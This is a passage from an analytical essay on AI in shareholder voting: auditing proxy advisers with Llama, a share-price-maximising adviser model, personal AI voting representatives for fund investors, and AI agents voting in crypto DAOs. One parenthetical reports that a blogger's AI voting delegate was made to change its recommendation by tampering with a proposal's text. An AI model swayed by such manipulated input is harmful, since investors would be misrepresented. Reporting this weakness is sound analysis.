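The tests are much less convincing for shareholder support. Companies publish their vote results, so the training data may well have included them, and Lee and Souther report the test without names only for agreement with ISS. The tests are also much less convincing for another of their findings. After an AI "For" on an environmental or social proposal that failed, the company had roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many serious environmental or social incidents the next year. ISS's recommendations did not predict such an increase. But newspapers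 cover these incidents heavily, and a model trained on reports of an oil spill may be more likely to support a proposal that preceded the spill.

Removing company names would not rule this out. One proposal in the study, put to Abbott's shareholders in 2013, mentions a chief executive called Mr. White who stood to receive $26 million, which is enough to identify the company. The instruction about dates is also unreliable. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what they could have known before 2023. They compared accuracy on events from before the models' training ended with accuracy on later events, which the models could not have seen. The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage that memory gave. On business questions it removed 91%, and shareholder votes may be closer to those than to elections.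 However, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models recalled economic and financial figures despite both masking and instructions.

The votes of 2025 and 2026 would provide a cleaner test, because Llama cannot have seen them and the results are public, even though ISS's recommendations are not. If the AI's "For" recommendations still go with extra support in those years, memorization can't be the reason.

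### A check on the human adviser

The most promising use of this method is to audit the advisers. Each season, a fund that pays ISS could have a model apply ISS's guidelines and a person review the proposals on which the model and ISS disagree. The model could make mistakes and still be useful, as long as it identified proposals that need review better than chance. In Lee and Souther's sample, it would have flagged 1,140 of 4,566 proposals, and ISS sided with management on 599 of those. The model earns no consulting fees, and because anyone can download it, ISS could rerun the check and dispute the result. Lee and Souther propose using AI as a benchmark for the advisers, not as a replacement.

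When the model flags an ISS recommendation, ISS may have broken its rules, the model may have misread them, or ISS may have had information the model lacked. Lee and Souther have no expert verdicts on the quarter of cases where the model and ISS disagree, so nobody knows how often each explanation applies. A flag is clearest where the guideline allows no exceptions, but only two guidelines were that strict in 2021. They covered four of the 345 proposals, and a person could check those four without AI.

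There will be even less to check in future. ISS generally supported proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political contributions until February 2026, when it began judging them case by case, according to Akin Gump's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies*. Glass Lewis plans to have no standard recommendations from 2027. Shareholder proposals are also becoming rarer. Randall reports that their number reached a new low in 2026, and it could fall further if the SEC carries out its plan to drop the federal rule that governs them. Experts quoted in Webb and Gambetta's *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (2026) think lawsuits might delay this.

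The auditor would also have to choose its model in advance and stick to it. Otherwise, someone who wanted to embarrass ISS could try Llama, Qwen3 and a dozen other models, then publish the results from whichever disagreed with ISS most. Lee's *Pilot Service*, which has offered AI recommendations on shareholder proposals since September 2025, lets the model's answers vary between runs. That variation is fine for a sponsor trying out an argument, but not for an audit.

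Even a perfect audit would only show whether ISS follows its own rules. A saver who disagrees with those rules gains nothing from having them applied consistently. One response is to drop the rules and train a model to favour whatever raises the share price, as the next section describes. Another is to use the client's rules instead. Most of Glass Lewis's fund clients already have a custom policy, and a model could check each recommendation against it.

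Savers could check their fund managers in the same way. JPMorgan's guidelines and its mutual funds' votes are both public, so anyone could use a downloaded model to test whether the votes match the guidelines, without access to Proxy IQ's inner workings.

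## An AI adviser trained to raise the share price

In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past votes and the share-price movements around them. It recommends whichever result it predicts will be better for the share price. Unlike Lee and Souther, they gave their model no voting guidelines to apply. They then checked whether prices did better in later years when votes went the way the model recommended.

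### From past prices to a recommendation

The aim is to maximise the value of the company. Nobody can directly observe how a vote affects that value, so Bakker and colleagues instead use the abnormal return over three days, from the day before the vote to the day after. This is the part of a share's return that isn't explained by the overall market or the performance of similar companies. If a share rises 1.5% when a 1% rise was expected, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

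The model reaches a recommendation in three steps:

1. Bakker and colleagues split past proposals into those that passed and those that failed, and train separate models on each group to predict the abnormal return.
2. For a new proposal, the first set of models predicts the return if it passes, and the second set predicts the return if it fails.
3. The recommendation is "For" if the first prediction is higher, and "Against" otherwise.

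Suppose a company's management asks shareholders to approve a new share plan for its staff. The models predict an abnormal return of +0.6% if the plan passes and +0.1% if it fails, so the recommendation is "For". If the predictions were -0.4% and -0.1%, it would be "Against". The recommendation depends only on which prediction is higher, so a tiny difference produces the same recommendation as a large one.

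The model's inputs are whether management or a shareholder sponsored the proposal, which of seven broad topics it belongs to, and eleven facts about the company, such as its size, debt, profitability and environmental score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assigned the topics, and the model isn't given the text of the proposal. Two directors standing for election at the same meeting would therefore get the same recommendation, even if one of them had missed every board meeting.

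### Why the test uses close votes

If everybody expects a director to win 95% of the vote, the share price already reflects her election, so it doesn't move when she wins. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) found no significant price reaction to votes that passed or failed by large margins.

The results of close votes are more surprising, and they also allow a fairer comparison. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one where it gets 49.9%, but the proposal passes only at the first. If their share prices then diverge, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Companies where a proposal gets 70% and 30% may differ in many other ways.

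Bakker and colleagues therefore use only proposals within 20 percentage points of the majority threshold. These made up 4,270 of the more than 200,000 proposals at American companies from 2007 to 2024, or about 2%. The study provides no evidence on whether the model gives good advice on the other 98%.

To prevent hindsight from affecting the results, the models that predict returns were first trained on data from 2007 to 2014, then moved forward a year at a time, always predicting from earlier data. The final test covers 2,053 proposals from 2020 to 2024. This is a much better safeguard than instructing a language model to ignore later events, because the return models use only the numbers they were given. GPT-5.2's training data may include later events, but that would hardly help it sort proposals into topics.

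### Returns when the vote matched the model

| Distance from the threshold | Proposals | Return if the result matched the model | Return if it didn't | Gap, in points | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | +0.66% | -0.86% | 1.51 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Within 5 points | 388 | +0.03% | -0.94% | 0.97 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | +0.15% | -0.78% | 0.93 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
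| Within 10 points | 816 | +0.19% | -0.56% | 0.76 | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Within 20 points | 2,053 | -0.11% | -0.43% | 0.47 | -0.1 to 1.1 |

The ranges follow from the paper's standard errors, and the gap in the last row is also adjusted for differences between companies, topics and years. The gap averages about 1 percentage point. Chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those in the first four rows, but it could reasonably explain the one in the last row. The wider bands include the narrower ones, so the rows are not independent evidence. In the first four rows, most of the gap comes from prices falling when shareholders went against the model; when they went with it, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

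Share prices did no better when a vote's result matched the recommendation of ISS, a proxy adviser, than when it didn't. The same was true of Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser. Adding ISS's recommendations to the model's inputs didn't measurably improve the model.

Bakker and colleagues had to use imputed recommendations because neither ISS nor Glass Lewis now supplies its recommendations to academics. Zytnick (2025), in *Imputing Proxy Advisor Recommendations*, inferred them from how funds voted. If the funds that nearly always follow ISS all oppose a proposal, ISS probably did too. His method recovers 96.4% of ISS's recommendations with 99.6% accuracy, and 90.8% of Glass Lewis's with 99% accuracy, so imputation errors can't explain much of what Bakker and colleagues found. A bigger limitation is that these are the standard recommendations, and most of Glass Lewis's fund clients use a custom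 policy.

### Too much support for management?

Shareholders and the model disagree most about management's own proposals:

| Test proposals sponsored by | Passed | Model recommended "For" | ISS recommended "For" | Glass Lewis recommended "For" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 87% | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| Shareholders | 16% | 12% | 91% | 69% |

Bakker and colleagues conclude that shareholders support management too readily. In two-thirds of the close director elections, the director won even though the model had recommended voting against them. The same happened in about half of the close votes on executive pay.

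Overall, the result matched the model's recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 28% for ISS and 50% for Glass Lewis. These figures don't support Bakker and colleagues' suggestion that shareholders may be better than the advisers at spotting what raises value, because a sample of close votes is bound to contain many that ISS lost. Most management proposals pass easily, and those that come close to failing tend to be ones ISS opposes. Most shareholder proposals fail, and those that come close to passing tend to be ones ISS backs.

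The 53% agreement rate is also about what one would expect by chance. Shareholders passed 87% of management proposals and the model favoured 29%. If those choices were independent, they would agree 34.5% of the time, and they actually agreed 34.7% of the time. For shareholder proposals, the expected rate is 76% and the actual rate was 78%. If the proposals the model favours do raise value, shareholders as a group showed almost no sign of recognising them.

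### Would a simpler rule do as well?

The model recommended "Against" on 78% of the test proposals, so simply opposing management might account for much of its success. *Management (of) Proposals* (Babenko, Choi and Sen, 2022) examines management proposals from 2003 to 2015 that passed or failed by a percentage point or two. In the seven days around the meeting, the share price rose by 2.8% to 5.3% when the proposal failed and fell by 0.8% to 1.3% when it passed. An investor who opposed all of these proposals, knowing nothing about the companies, would have voted for the outcome that raised the share price on average.

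Bakker and colleagues compare their model with shareholders and the two advisers, but not with a fixed rule such as "always vote against management". Until somebody makes that comparison, their results are fairly good evidence that shareholders approve too many contested management proposals, but weaker evidence that the model can identify which of them should be rejected.

Always voting against shareholder proposals has done badly in the past. Cuñat and colleagues found that when a shareholder proposal on governance narrowly passed between 1997 and 2007, the company's share price gained 1.3% that day relative to companies where one narrowly failed. Much of this gain came from proposals to remove takeover defences. The model favoured only 12% of shareholder proposals in the test. Such proposals may have become less valuable, or seven broad topics may be too coarse to pick out the good ones.

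### Managers can influence close votes

The comparison depends on luck deciding close votes, but managers can see the tally as votes come in and act to change the result. In May 2009 Jarden Corporation held its annual meeting but postponed the vote on a new share-based pay plan by a week. The plan then passed by less than 0.3%. Babenko and colleagues found that about 3.5 times as many management proposals narrowly pass as narrowly fail, and they estimate that managers rescue about 65% of the proposals heading for a very narrow defeat.

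Shareholder proposals show the opposite pattern. In *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), Bach and Metzger found that 75% more of them failed by one percentage point than passed by one. In the published version, *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), they warn that researchers cannot routinely use close votes to show cause and effect.

Bakker and colleagues ran the standard test for this problem and found no sign of it, but they report a single test that combines management and shareholder proposals, which could hide the problem. Suppose 45 management proposals narrowly pass and 15 narrowly fail, while 30 shareholder proposals narrowly pass and 60 narrowly fail. Each kind is lopsided, but the combined totals are 75 passes and 75 failures, so the test would miss both imbalances.

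The price reactions are still informative. Babenko and colleagues point out that when a proposal passes, investors can only raise their estimate of its chances, so the direction of the price change shows whether they think the proposal is good for the company. The size of the change is harder to interpret because it depends on how surprised they were. Likewise, the direction of Bakker and colleagues' main result is more trustworthy than the figure of 1 percentage point.

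### Three days and the long run

A three-day return can understate or overstate a proposal's long-run value. Most shareholder proposals are only advisory. Cuñat and colleagues cite an estimate that a narrow pass makes a company only 20.7 percentage points more likely to carry out a proposal, so the price reaction understates the value of the change itself. But a defeat for management may also raise the price because traders expect a takeover or a new chief executive, whatever the merits of the proposal.

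Bakker and colleagues offer two checks. The first uses votes that fell within 2.5 points of the threshold and on which the model predicted a larger than usual difference. After 180 trading days, the companies where the result matched the model were 13 percentage points ahead of the others. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $1.3 billion from a single vote, which is hard to believe. The comparison uses fewer than 181 proposals, so a handful of companies that did well for unrelated reasons could account for much of the gap.

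The second check, on votes within 7.5 points, looks at the accounts a year later. Where the result had matched the model, growth was higher on four measures:

- profit relative to assets, by 1.2 percentage points;
- profit relative to sales, by 3.6 points;
- sales, by 5.9 points;
- sales per employee, by 6.1 points.

These four findings are closer to two, because the first two both depend on profit and the last two both depend on sales. Three other measures showed no significant difference. One of them was the company's market value relative to its assets, which is a problem because the model was meant to raise market value.

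### If funds started using it

A fund would have to know before the meeting which votes would be close. Bakker and colleagues trained a second model to predict this. Across all 999 proposals that it predicted would fall within 20 points of the threshold, the gap in returns was 0.4 points, which is smaller than its standard error. The gap was 1.4 points among those that ended up within 2.5 points of the threshold, but a fund can't identify those in advance.

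The model could also become harder to train if many funds adopted it. Suppose a pay package is heading for 52% support, and funds with 30% of the votes are evenly split on it. If those funds all adopt the model and it recommends "Against", support drops to 37%. Traders who know how the model works will expect this, so the share price will move before the meeting and hardly at all on the day. Shareholders may still be better off, but the three-day return will no longer reflect it, and the model will have little new data to learn from. Managers would adapt too, for instance by withdrawing proposals the model was likely to oppose.

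### One objective for all owners

Even if the model worked perfectly, some owners would not want to follow its advice. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Suppose a company can make $100 million with a process that does $40 million of damage to its neighbours, or $90 million with a clean one. The clean process gives up 25 cents of profit for each dollar of damage it avoids. A shareholder who minds the damage more than the lost profit will vote for the clean process, even though a model that maximises the share price will recommend the dirty one.

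The traditional reply, which Hart and Zingales trace to the economist Milton Friedman, is that the company should make the money and let shareholders do good with it. That works if shareholders can repair the damage for less than the extra $10 million. If repairs cost $40 million, or are impossible, shareholders would do better to prevent the damage.

Even an owner who cares only about money may not want each company to maximise its own share price. A saver with an index fund has a stake in most large companies, so she gains little if one of them raises its share price by taking customers from another.

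Investors choose different aims when asked. Vanguard (2025) reported that roughly 82,000 people picked a voting policy in its funds in 2025, and no policy attracted more than 35% of them. An environmental and social policy attracted 42% of participating brokerage clients aged 44 and under, but 17% of older ones. The "Wealth-Focused" policy, which sounds closest to Bakker and colleagues' aim, attracted 26% of men and 14% of women. The age gap persisted in 2026, according to *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026). These investors took the trouble to choose a policy, so they may hold stronger views than most savers.

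Proxy advisers face the same difficulty. *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) models advisers whose clients give different weights to social effects and financial returns. An adviser with a single policy makes the most money by using the average of its clients' weights, counting more heavily the clients who care most about their voting record. Suppose two-thirds of the clients put no weight on social effects, one-third put a weight of 0.9 on them, and all care equally about their record. The adviser will use a weight of 0.3, and will sometimes recommend proposals that two-thirds of its clients would reject. Bakker and colleagues' model uses a weight of zero, which in this example matches the majority's weight exactly but is far from the minority's 0.9.

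Bakker and colleagues accept that shareholders may have other goals. They present the recommendations "not as a prescription for how shareholders should vote" but as a benchmark that shows what it costs to vote for something other than value. This is a sensible answer in principle. A pension fund that wants companies to report their emissions might well vote for a proposal to require it if the predicted cost was 0.1% of the share price, and reconsider if it was 3%.

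The model can't estimate the effect of a single vote on the share price with anything like that precision. Judging from the standard errors, three-day returns in the test typically differ from their average by about 5 percentage points. The fund would need around 800 close votes to detect a 1-point advantage reliably, which is about as many as the test had within 10 points of the threshold in five years. The fund could therefore follow bad advice for a long time without noticing. The model also doesn't use the proposal's text, so its estimate would be the same for a modest reporting request as for a drastic one on the same broad topic.

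In Câmara and colleagues' model, the problem of conflicting aims disappears once there are as many advisers as types of investor. Human advisers could hardly write a separate policy for every saver, but software might be able to. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which Bakker and Demir also co-wrote, proposes having software do this.

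## A personal AI representative for every investor

Fulay and colleagues propose that a fund learn what each of its investors wants, have a language model predict how each would vote on every proposal, and add up the predictions to decide the fund's vote. Investors wouldn't have to read proxy statements or settle for somebody else's policy. In their example, an investor generally supports climate proposals but makes exceptions for the industry she works in. No fund's menu of voting policies has an option for her, but a model that knows about the exceptions could apply them.

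The proposal is a design and a research agenda, and its inventors haven't tried it with real shareholders. Most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from the voting menus that funds already offer and from crypto organisations in which AI agents have cast real votes.

### From predictions to a vote

For any proposal *k*, the fund's predicted support is a weighted sum over its *n* investors:

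**v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ**

- vᵢ is the weight of investor *i*. It equals the money she has put into the fund, sᵢ, divided by the money all the investors have put in.
- πᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that she would support the proposal. In full it is P(yᵢₖ = 1 | xᵢ, pₖ), where yᵢₖ is her vote (1 for, 0 against), xᵢ is what the model knows about her preferences, and pₖ is the proposal.

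A fund could estimate πᵢ by using one model for everybody and putting each investor's answers in the prompt. It would either read the probability off the model's output or prompt the model for a confidence estimate. Alternatively, it could train the model further on investors' past choices. Fulay and colleagues think this could be more accurate but less general, since a model whose extra training covered only environmental and social choices might do badly on other topics.

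Suppose three investors own a fund that holds 10 million shares in a company:

| Investor | Share of the fund | Predicted support | Contribution to "For" | Contribution after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.9 | 40.5% | 45% |
| B | 35% | 0.4 | 14% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0.4 | 8% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 62.5% | 45% |

Predicted support is 62.5%, so the fund votes for the proposal. But Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each investor's prediction to a yes or no before adding them up, which lowers support to 45%, so the fund votes against. They leave open whether the fund should cast all its shares with the majority or split them in proportion to support. The same three predictions can therefore lead the fund to cast all 10 million shares or none for the proposal if it follows the majority, or 6.25 million or 4.5 million if it splits them.

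Rounding is the worse choice here. Any two of these investors hold a majority, so the proposal should win whenever at least two support it. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the three investors decide independently, there is a 59% chance of that happening. The distortion can be bigger in a large fund. If a million equal investors each have a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, about 600,000 will support it, but rounding counts all one million as supporters.

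But the unrounded sum works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning about 90% of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.9 really would vote for the proposal. If the model is overconfident and A's true probability is 0.6, support is 49% and the fund should vote against.

The investors would probably never learn about any of this. Fulay and colleagues want each investor to get a notification with her representative's decision and the reasons for it, but C's notification would presumably show "Against" whichever method the fund used.

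The wording of the prompt is just as hard to see. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a bot that a political scientist built to imitate the proxy adviser ISS. Small changes to the bot's instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often it agreed with ISS. If a fund uses one prompt for all its investors, a phrase like that could shift millions of predictions in the same direction.

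### What investors do with a menu

Pass-through voting already gives fund investors some say, but most make little effort to use it. Fulay and colleagues note that only 2% of eligible retail investors took part in Vanguard's pilot. In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the programme's first three years. They estimate that investors with 2.8% of the assets in eight funds took part in 2025, ranging from 1.1% to 5.1% by fund.

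The jump to half a million participants that Vanguard reported this year came mostly from opening the programme to more funds. According to Vanguard, 3.4% of eligible assets took part in 2025, and the share has since risen only to 3.8%. In an Ipsos survey of 914 investors that Almazora cites, 55% expressed strong interest in such programmes, so evidently many people who like the idea of having a choice don't go on to make one.

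Institutions are more willing to take part. At BlackRock, whose clients are mostly institutions, clients with 22% of the money in eligible index funds ($812 billion of $3.65 trillion) do so. Institutions have larger stakes, and they have staff to read the options.

Savers at Vanguard don't always choose how their shares are voted, because, as Brav and colleagues point out, Vanguard lets a company choose the policy for its employees' retirement plan. Nearly 80 plan sponsors now take part on behalf of more than a million savers, about twice the number of investors who chose for themselves. The share of participating assets assigned to the policy that follows each company's board rose from 24% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and employers' choices may account for part of the increase. If so, pass-through voting has sometimes moved the vote from a fund manager to the executives of another company.

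The menu is also narrower than it looks. Brav and colleagues compared its policies with Vanguard's own votes on 12,769 proposals, and separately on the 302 where ISS had opposed management:

| Policy | Differed from Vanguard, all proposals | Differed from Vanguard, where ISS opposed management |
|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 28.3% | 49.7% |

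On all 49 environmental proposals, the Board-Aligned and Wealth-Focused policies voted exactly as Vanguard did. A saver who wanted to support some of these proposals and oppose others had little choice beyond the ESG policy, which also affects many other votes. It opposes any auditor that has clearly served a company for 20 years or more, and it voted against 44% of all auditors. It also opposed some directors whom Glass Lewis's standard policy would have supported, and in 350 of 1,014 such cases, Brav and colleagues could find no reason in its published guidelines.

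Giving savers more policies to choose from would help, but few would read them. This is the best argument for personal representatives, because a model can combine a saver's preferences in ways no menu could list.

Wider participation could change some results. Brav and colleagues found that 14 of 132 close votes in 2025 would have flipped if all Vanguard's investors had chosen policies in the same proportions as the few who did. At CoStar, a property-data company, the executive pay package passed with 53.8% support. Vanguard's funds held 66.5 million of the 377 million votes cast and mostly supported it. The Wealth-Focused and ESG policies, which 41% of participating assets followed, both opposed it. Switching 41% of Vanguard's votes from for to against would have cut support to 46.5%.

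Spreading out a large manager's votes weakens whichever side the manager was on, so it can also help management. In 2024 Vanguard backed two shareholder proposals at Tesla that narrowly passed, and both would have failed if its votes had been split this way.

Personal representatives could bring full participation at once, so these flips are a rough guide to what the representatives might change. But the CoStar result depends on splitting the shares in proportion to investors' choices. About 59% of participating assets followed policies that supported the package, so it would have passed if the fund had cast all its shares with the majority. As Almazora describes it, the SEC's December guidance has funds reflect savers' preferences proportionally and lets savers either state their preferences or pick from a menu. That seems to leave room for an AI that works from stated preferences.

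### How well a model can predict one person's vote

Fulay and colleagues rely on research from 2023 and 2024 that tested models on surveys and policy statements, not company ballots. Small and colleagues (2023) found that models given a person's votes on some policy statements predicted that person's votes on new ones accurately and with good calibration. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models predict the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities, and Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that models can caricature the groups they imitate. Park and colleagues (2024) got more accurate and less biased predictions by first interviewing people at length.

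Today's models are much stronger, so these studies probably understate how accurate the predictions could be. It's less clear that the gap in accuracy between groups has closed, and that gap matters most for the investors the proposal is meant to help. Investors with typical views are already fairly well served by a fund manager who votes as most people would, so those with unusual views gain the most from having their own representatives. But models are also most likely to get their views wrong.

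Policy choices at Vanguard differ by age, but an investor's age group is still a weak guide to which policy they would choose. Among participants under 30 who hold their funds directly at Vanguard, 38% chose the ESG policy, so a model that assigned it to all of them would be wrong for the other 62%.

The remedy is to ask people more questions, but many investors may not answer them. Investors with over 96% of the eligible money at Vanguard haven't picked one of five policies, so they seem unlikely to sit through a long interview about executive pay. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the time investors spend teaching a representative and how faithfully it represents them. A fund could let its manager vote the shares of people who give no answers, in which case the system would be pass-through voting with better options. Or it could guess their views from their age and holdings,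 and give them the representative of a typical person like them.

Cost might also lead a fund to group people. Vanguard faces about 170,000 votes a year, according to Brav and colleagues. Predicting every vote for 10 million investors would take 1.7 trillion predictions, which would cost $170 million at a hundredth of a cent each. The real cost would be lower because nobody owns every fund. Vanguard could also reduce it by making one prediction for each group of similar investors, but the larger the groups, the closer this gets to a menu.

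Accuracy figures can also mislead. Directors typically win over 90% of the vote, so a model that predicts "For" for everybody will score well on director elections without any information about individual investors. A useful test would use contested proposals and report the results for people who disagree with the majority.

It should also record each person's vote before showing her the prediction. The political scientist in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* first worked out a statement of his or her views with Claude Opus 4.5, then asked for a recommendation on a proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI. The model recommended voting no, for reasons the author recognised as the author's own. This is encouraging, but it is a single vote, and someone who reads a fluent argument in her own vocabulary may decide that she agreed with it all along. (The author then got the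 delegate to change its recommendation by tampering with the proposal's text, a weakness that a later section covers.)

### Informed preferences and investor assemblies

Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually vote as investors would with the time and knowledge to study each proposal. They take the idea from Yudkowsky (2004), who used the term "extrapolated volition" to mean what people would choose if they knew more and had thought longer.

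A fund can check a prediction of how an investor would vote by asking her, but this doesn't work for a prediction of how she would vote if she had studied the proposal, because she hasn't studied it. Suppose an investor says she supports climate reports, and her representative votes against one because the company already publishes most of the data. If she objects, the representative may have misjudged her, or she might change her mind after reading the board's reply. The fund can't tell which unless she reads the reply, and the fund could answer any complaint by saying that she would agree if she knew more.

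The fund could partly test whether the representatives can predict what investors would conclude after reflection. It could ask a random group of investors how they would vote, give them a week and a balanced briefing, and ask again. If the representatives had predicted the second set of votes from the first set of answers, that would be good evidence. But the result could depend on who writes the briefing, since two fair-minded briefings could lead the same person to different conclusions. Fulay and colleagues recognise the danger of imposing one "correct" preference and suggest letting investors approve or reject the model's prediction of their conclusions. That seems right, though it takes up some of the attention that the representative was meant to save.

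Investor assemblies would get informed opinions from real people. Zingales, Hart and Landemore (2025) propose recruiting about 150 of a fund's investors at random to hear from experts, discuss the moral trade-offs in company decisions, and write guidelines for the fund manager to follow. These assemblies are modeled on citizens' assemblies, which governments have used for questions such as abortion and electoral reform. Landemore also co-wrote the proposal for AI representatives, which may be why that proposal treats investor assemblies and AI representatives as complements.

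The members of an assembly act as trustees, who are free to reach conclusions that other investors haven't, whereas an AI representative is more like a delegate with instructions. Discussion among members may also be valuable, since people can change one another's minds and find compromises, and nobody knows whether a model could simulate that. Fulay and colleagues' objections to assemblies are mostly practical. Assemblies take up members' time, powerful companies might try to capture them, and the people who accept the invitation may be unusual.

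Even if everyone accepted, a random group of 150 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is fine when investors lean heavily one way but not when they are evenly split. An assembly also can't go through thousands of ballots, but it could write the guidelines and leave a model to apply them, much as Lee and Souther had Llama apply ISS's. The fund could also use the assembly's before-and-after votes to test the representatives.

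### AI agents that vote in crypto organisations

In a fund, the manager would still cast the vote based on the representatives' combined choices, but in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an AI agent can vote directly. People who own a DAO's crypto tokens vote on its spending and rules, usually with one vote per token, and software can carry out the result automatically. Turnout is often well below 10% of eligible members, according to research cited in *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025). DAOs therefore share companies' problem of low turnout, but they have public voting records and fewer intermediaries.

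Several projects have used AI agents as voting representatives. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes the UOMI Network, where agents cast token holders' votes according to preset rules. At its peak, the Event Horizon platform had more than 200 agents and handled over $204 million in delegated votes, according to the blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. People were willing to delegate, but these figures don't measure whether the agents voted as those people wished. The same post describes a rapid collapse of such projects between September 2025 and March 2026.

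NEAR, a blockchain project, has the most ambitious plan. Its roadmap starts with AI assistants, moves on to AI delegates that vote, and ends with an AI chief executive. House of Stake, NEAR's governance body, has also announced a partnership with Stanford OpenLab to study and prototype AI agents for governance. The announcement describes planned research, so it is not evidence that the delegates vote well or raise turnout.

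The idea survived the collapse, and in February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote on her behalf. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with him that low turnout and concentrated power are problems but rejects his solution. BeTrueCore, which is developing a rival system, wants people to cast their own votes, with cryptography to keep those votes secret and protect voters from social pressure.

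The closest thing to a test of AI voters is a simulation by Capponi and colleagues, who ran one agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the agent gathered the text, forum comments, the running tally, price data and the results of similar proposals. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

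The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. In the typical proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power, so nearly any sensible rule would match the result. The gap also depends on the averaging method. The 76.6% figure gives equal weight to each person who voted at least five times. The paper's breakdown by type implies about 88% for human voters when averaged over proposals instead. Weighted by tokens, the agent scored 91.2% and human voters 90.8%.

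When no option had more than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. On the two-option proposals in that group, it matched 58.1% of the time, a little better than a coin toss. Capponi and colleagues don't report how often humans matched the result on these 156 proposals, so they can't show that the agent keeps its advantage over humans when the vote is close.

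Matching the result is also the wrong goal for a personal representative. If a token holder is always in the minority, an agent that matched every result would score 100% and vote against her every time. She needs to know how often the agent votes as she would have, and the simulation couldn't measure that because it had one agent with one objective for everybody.

DAOs also show that higher turnout needn't give small owners more power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals at two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, that found as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. Agents for thousands of small holders would raise turnout, but they could change a result only if those holders together owned enough tokens to outvote the largest few. AI could concentrate power further if a few sophisticated agents came to dominate. A DAO could limit the share of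 votes that AI agents may cast, but none currently does.

### Can owners who hardly vote lose anything?

Fulay and colleagues accept that people may gradually lose influence as AI takes over their decisions, but they think shareholder voting could be an exception. Most retail investors have so little influence over votes now that a representative trained on their preferences could only add to it. Representatives would also reduce the extra sway that small, motivated groups have because other investors don't vote. Representatives might even make investors more interested, by explaining unexpected votes and pointing out proposals on issues they care about.

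This argument is strong, because a saver whose fund manager votes without asking her can't become less involved than she already is. But the manager already votes her shares, sometimes the way she would like. If the manager's vote matches what 60 out of 100 savers want, representatives that get 55 right would leave the group worse off, even though every saver would have her own representative. Representatives should therefore be compared with the fund manager's record, not with shares going unvoted.

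Some owners already pay attention to voting, such as retail investors who vote their own shares and savers who have picked a policy at Vanguard, and they might pay less if an agent voted for them. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) makes the best case for worrying about this. It grants that agents could end low turnout in DAOs, since they can vote on Sunday nights and during summer holidays, but warns that people would have poor control if agents did most of the voting. An agent confined to one organisation's affairs may miss a change in the wider economy, and an owner who trusts the agent too much may miss it too.

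NEAR's experience with human delegates suggests this worry is reasonable. *House of Stake 2.0* reports that some delegates built up substantial voting power while abstaining or barely voting. Token holders could have seen this in the public record, but many evidently didn't move their votes to other delegates. An AI delegate wouldn't forget to vote, so its owner would have even less reason to check its voting record.

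Notifications may not fix this. An index fund that owns 500 companies with ten items on each ballot votes 5,000 times a year, and nobody will read 5,000 explanations, so the software has to choose which votes to show the investor. If it has her views on executive pay wrong, it won't flag its votes on pay as surprising, and those are the ones she most needs to see. A random sample of its votes would be duller to read but more likely to reveal the mistake.

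Fulay and colleagues call for pilots, run with fund managers, that follow investors over time. A fund could give representatives to a random half of the investors who volunteer and, a year later, compare how much the two halves know about the companies they own. Well before a voting deadline, it could also send some investors a draft vote that plainly contradicts what they told their representative, and count how many object.

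## Standing instructions to vote with the board

Since September 2025 the SEC's staff have cleared three companies, Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla, to offer individual shareholders a standing instruction, an order that settles their votes at every later meeting until they withdraw it. In all three programmes the order is to vote as the company's board recommends. This doesn't require AI, because a computer can copy the board's recommendations off the ballot. The personal representatives that Fulay and colleagues propose would try to work out what each investor wants, whereas these programmes leave the decision to the board, even though shareholders are voting on the board's own nominees and the pay it has approved.

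### Joining, overriding and leaving

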